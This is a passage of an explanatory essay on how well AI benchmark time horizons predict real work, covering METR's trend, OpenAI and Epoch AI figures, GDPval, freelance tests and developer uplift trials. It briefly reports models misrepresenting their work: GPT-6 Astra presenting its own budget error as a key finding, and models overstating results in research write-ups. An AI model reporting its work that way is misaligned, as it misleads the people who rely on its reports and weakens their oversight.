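An error that grows with task length would not cancel out of the doubling time. If a task's true length is proportional to t^a, where t is its measured length, the true doubling time is the measured one divided by a. One possible cause, which ErnestScribbler identifies, is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and a would be above 1. With a = 1.2, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of 109 days. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

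*weirdml time horizons* applies the method to WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds a similar doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). Its time horizons differ greatly from METR's, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Opus 4.6. The author couldn't afford to time people and instead asked language models to predict how long a human researcher would take. These predictions are a weak basis for the horizons themselves, but if they were all off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

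A horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks as much as on the model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits the same kind of curve to programming puzzles, treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than fixed properties of the models. It is reasonable to compare two models' horizons on the same tasks, but not to compare METR's 12 hours with WeirdML's 38, which come from different tasks.

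### What a time horizon does not mean

According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review has observed that people often misinterpret METR's plot. The most common mistake is to read a horizon, which is measured in human working time, as how long an agent can run unattended. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of a working week, it can complete about half of the test tasks that take a person a week, and it may need only a few hours for each. One agent ran for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task, but that does not mean it has a 19-day horizon.

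GPT-5 either always succeeds or always fails on many two-hour tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. Suppose an agent has to succeed at the same task in all four of its attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every task of a given length, the agent would need an 84% success rate to manage this half the time, and with GPT-5's slope the horizon would shrink by a factor of almost eight. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that it shrinks by a factor of only about 2.4 on average across models, so an agent that has done a task once will quite often do it again.

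A horizon also can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a run, the question behind Ord's change of mind. Zhao proves that falling, constant and rising risks can all produce the same curve whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is.

Reading the curve as the course of a single run also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on two open reasoning models by giving them the same generated problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when they had to do twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. The problems were artificial, so the effect may differ in size on METR's tasks, but the assumption can't be taken for granted.

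A horizon does not measure the share of a job that an agent can do. METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do an employee's day of work. First, the agent is compared with a newcomer, while most employees know their company's software, customers and history. Second, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Third, a program can score the tasks, whereas much real work involves other people and has no agreed measure of success.

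METR has tried to measure how messy its tasks are by rating each one on 16 kinds of "messiness". The average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Within that narrow range, agents do worse on the messier tasks. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work.

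## Comparing test scores with real work

People often share METR's plot as a sign that AI models will soon replace many office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes. But METR's tasks, like most benchmark tasks, come with clear instructions, all the necessary files and a program that decides what counts as success. Jobs rarely do. The shop owner's bookkeeping is an example:

| Difference | In a typical test | In the shop |
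|---|---|---|
| Unwritten context | The instructions hold what the agent needs | The owner always records one supplier's rebates separately but never wrote this down |
| Unclear goals | A fixed target | "Get the accounts into shape" |
| Other people | Nobody, or a simulation | The accountant must agree to the new format and is on holiday |
| Slow feedback | A result within minutes or hours | The tax office objects a year later |
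| No automatic check | Tests or a validator | Somebody has to read the report and decide whether it is any good |

MirrorCode, where an agent can answer every question using the original program and its tests, is at the easy end of all five. An agent can therefore rebuild a 16,000-line toolkit and still fail at a much smaller job.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't usable

In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work is usable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found that none of it was fit to merge as it stood. The code lacked tests or documentation, or was poorly written. Even the code that passed needed an average of 26 minutes' more work, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken people.

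A METR note from March 2026 found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected solutions might have been accepted after one revision.

Both comparisons concern models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may write tidier code, but passing tests still wouldn't show it.

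### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

METR's recent evaluations suggest that models improve faster on checkable work than on work that needs judgement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

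Kinniment and colleagues' November update included tasks chosen to test this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of rated conceptual arguments in September (METR, 2026).

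METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. METR presumably would not use every design that passes that bar.

METR's researchers are unusually well qualified to judge the evaluation-design task, since they would use the designs. Scores on the philosophical task are harder to interpret, because a model can lose marks by disagreeing with human raters who are not always right.

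Training probably explains part of the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is easy in mathematics and coding but hard when choosing a research direction. Performance on hard-to-check tasks is also hard to measure, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### OpenAI's figures from its own researchers

A company that uses agents all day can count how often they finish the tasks its staff give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March.

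Success rates vary widely around the average. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, which serves finished models to users. A programmer can usually measure whether inference code is fast and correct, so ease of checking alone wouldn't predict this order. But inference code also has to fit a large private system with its own unwritten rules.

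OpenAI employees chose which tasks to give to agents, so these tasks aren't a random sample of everything its researchers do. The 46% figure overstates what agents could do across the whole job if researchers keep the tasks they think agents can't do. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the models improve, in which case the rise from 23% understates the progress.

The judging is also less exact than in a benchmark, because everyday requests come with no reference solutions or timed human attempts. The success rates and task lengths are therefore both estimates. However, somebody wanted these tasks done, which is not true of most benchmark tasks.

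### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are badly misleading. METR has no reliable horizon for many recent models, so Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The next step is to estimate what horizon METR's data would imply for a model with that score. The comparison uses 80% horizons, and the ratios are very large:

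| Horizon from benchmarks or forecasts | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Estimated for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast | 111 | 114 |

The second row corresponds to a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the row's ratios gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios in the second row are about four times those in the first only because they compare the companies' figures with a stronger model, so the first row is the fairer comparison.

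The ratio of 33 can be converted into a success rate. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, the benchmark estimate for the same model is 33 times that, or 6.6 hours. If the model's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, its 50% horizon is about 36 hours, and it should complete 89% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI reports 46% for tasks of two to four hours. The 89% figure is only a rough guide because it relies on an older model's slope, but the gap is too large to be a rounding error.

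Naam's essay lists three objections from critics, including that the index is a poor basis for estimating horizons. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives this objection some support. Astra scores 166 on the index overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the overall score probably overstates how well Astra would do on them.

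The correction is small, though. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Astra's overall score is only two points above its software score and four points above the overall score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a few months earlier. The error in the index would have to be far larger than two points to explain the gap.

Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that nobody saved, or the agent may lack permission to open a file. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's slope, this makes the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter but the 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

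If about 19% of tasks were impossible, that alone would produce the whole 33-fold gap at 80%. But the same agent should then complete 72% of three-hour tasks, far above OpenAI's 46%. Impossible tasks could therefore explain the gap at 80% without explaining most of the shortfall on longer work, unless long tasks are much more likely to be impossible.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's comparison. The best evidence about Anthropic's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending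 on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

That measures how quickly the models improve, so it can't substitute for an internal horizon. Naam reasonably asks Anthropic to publish one. In the meantime, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in Epoch AI's test of real office tasks, which is evidence against a large lead among released models.

A better explanation is that the two horizons use different units. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company would naturally estimate how long its own staff need. When METR examined a few issues from its own code in 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same applies at OpenAI, a three-hour task for an employee is a 15-to-54-hour task by METR's clock. The predictions then look like this:

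| Assumption | Predicted success on three-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon taken at face value | 89% |
| 19% of tasks are impossible | 72% |
| Staff are 5 times as fast as newcomers | about 67% |
| Staff are 18 times as fast as newcomers | about 42% |
| OpenAI's reported figure, two to four hours | 46% |

The difference between staff and newcomers could therefore explain the whole gap on tasks of this length. At 80% success, it would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold, and a modest share of impossible tasks could explain the rest. This estimate relies on a few issues in one organisation's code, so it shows only that the two kinds of data could be compatible. Either way, Naam is right that benchmark horizons shouldn't be read as hours of an employee's work.

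Naam's other claim, that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks imply, is weaker. It concerns OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, but on the two-to-four-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9. If the odds fall with task length as steeply as they do for GPT-5, the horizon doubled 1.9 times in that period, or once every 3.8 months, close to the recent benchmark trend. Both findings could be right if a persistent share of failures holds down the 80% horizon while the agents improve on everything else.

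### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a test built from tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best of six models, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

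Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch AI could hand 65% of the work to models. The requirements that models met may also have been the easier ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

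GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, an error that would have been hard to catch from the final report alone. In a graphic-design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. The human designer's chart was clean and simple.

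Epoch AI had also removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first attempt. Staff have partly automated that step. Removing the task is sensible, but it means the average score covers only work that agents can't yet do. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as models master them, the score could stay near 65% while agents take over more of the job.

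*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested a narrower problem, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one. A program can measure how well a training method works, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the first two models' poor results. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, as Astra did in the pilot experiment. Someone who delegates research therefore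 needs to check the agent's conclusions as well as its code.

### GDPval, freelance projects and real shops

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests a much wider range of jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the models' results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. The judges rated its work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

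This removes one of the five differences, since people judge the quality of the work. The others mostly remain, because the agent gets full instructions and the relevant files, makes one attempt, and never has to ask a colleague what the client wants.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects, and an agent succeeds if its result would be acceptable as paid work. When the index launched in late 2025, it had 240 projects in 23 fields, and the best agent completed six of them (2.5%). According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

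At about the same time, the best models scored nearly 50% on one test of real work and 2.5% on another. The agents and scoring rules differed, but much of the gap must come from the difference between the well-specified tasks in the first test and the whole projects in the second.

The 2.5% figure is now out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes Fable 5.2's improvement on the Remote Labor Index as large and important, and as evidence that it can handle projects that were previously impossible. Yet Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, so even among tests of real work, which model is better depends on the test.

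The tests also differ in the work they include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy because, they argue, many ordinary tasks will never justify the cost of the strongest models. Their test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law, and leaves out government and real estate. That choice is reasonable for tracking frontier models, but GDPval is more useful for someone who works in real estate.

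Real shops are a harder test than simulated ones. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Staff talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had made a profit in most of its runs of the first version of Vending-Bench, a simulation where customers couldn't haggle this way.

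Later models did better in the same project, but they also had better tools and a rule that they must check costs before quoting a price, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. Employees could still persuade them to consider bad deals.

### Does Factorio predict office work?

In the notes on version 0.3 of the Factorio Learning Environment, Hopkins and colleagues rank four developers' models in the order Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok. They report that the ranking and the gaps between the models were most similar to those on GDPval. They contrast this with exam-style tests, on which some of the models that were weaker at Factorio do better. If the claim held up, a game would be a cheap way to predict performance at work.

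Four models can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking about 4% of the time. But the team compared several benchmarks with Factorio and picked the most similar, which makes a chance match more likely. The notes list four others. If all five rankings were random, at least one would match Factorio's with probability 1 − (23/24)⁵, or 19%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were also only about one percentage point apart on GDPval. If they count as tied, either order of the two would match, and the chance that the rankings agree by luck on that test alone doubles to one in 12. The similar gaps add some evidence, but they come from the same four models.

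The Factorio and GDPval tests are still related. A generally stronger model tends to do better at everything, so the two rankings could agree even if Factorio tests nothing specific to office work. To check this properly, researchers would need to compare 20 or more models and see whether Factorio scores improve predictions of GDPval scores after accounting for general ability. Nobody can yet do this for current agents because no Factorio lab-play scores have been published for models from 2026.

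### Completing a task and helping a worker

Whether an agent saves time often depends on how long its work takes to check. It may save time even if it can't finish a job alone, or waste time even if it usually succeeds. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and the agent gets it right 60% of the time and otherwise produces nothing usable. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average job takes 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 64 minutes, which is longer than doing the job by hand.

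In METR's first trial of AI assistance, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The developers listed tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger trial from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

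| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes the later results understate the benefit of AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing to take part.

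Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that still take nine hours, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

Another problem is that a developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else while waiting, which makes the time spent on either task hard to record. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial's method unreliable for these reasons, but also says the data suggest "material acceleration". The trial justifies less confidence than that, because both later intervals include the possibility of no effect and METR called the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement.

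In November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids the choice of tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives an already trained model further training). METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

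The 1.8 figure comes from comparing two models, rather than work with and without AI, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people down on this task, part of the 1.8 would only offset that slowdown. The task also has a clear numerical goal, and models do best on that kind of work.

A large speed-up on one part of a job may have a small effect on the whole. METR (2026) uses a formula for this. If a researcher spent a share β of the time on coding before AI, and AI makes coding g times faster, the overall speed-up is

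U = [β g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work, such as choosing experiments or discussing results. Suppose coding took 40% of the researcher's time and is now five times faster. If code can't replace anything else (σ = 0), the researcher becomes about 1.5 times as productive, because the other 60% takes as long as before. If code replaces other work easily (σ = 2), for example by letting the researcher run many experiments instead of carefully choosing one, the researcher becomes 2.6 times as productive. METR doesn't know which value suits AI research, so it tests a range.

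OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful long before the agents can work alone. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Heavy use is weak evidence of value, though, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices and the researchers aren't spending their own money.

### Judging whether a score transfers to a job

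Someone deciding whether to give a job to an agent can use benchmarks to choose which models to try, and then test them on the job itself:

1. Decide what the finished work is, who accepts it, and whether the agent must work alone or with a person.
2. Draw about 30 recent tasks at random from the records. Include those that people abandoned, and note how long each one took the person who normally does it.
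3. Compare these tasks with the benchmark's, using the five differences at the start of this section. If the benchmark's tasks are tidier, expect a lower success rate on the job. If the agent already fails similar but tidier tasks, it probably isn't worth going further.
4. Run the agent with the documents, permissions and budget that it would really have, on a copy of any system it could damage.
5. Mix its work with human work, remove the names, and give everything to the usual reviewer. Record what the reviewer accepts, how long checking and repairs take, and any harm outside the task.
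6. Report separately the tasks that people couldn't complete either, so that impossible requests don't count against the agent alone.
7. Compare the total human time with and without the agent, and repeat the test when the model or the harness changes.

Suppose the shop's accountant accepts 24 of the 30 sets of monthly accounts that the agent prepares. The success rate is 80%, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. That rate may be good enough for drafts that the accountant reads anyway. If the agent paid a supplier twice in one of the six failures, the owner should still have a person approve payments.
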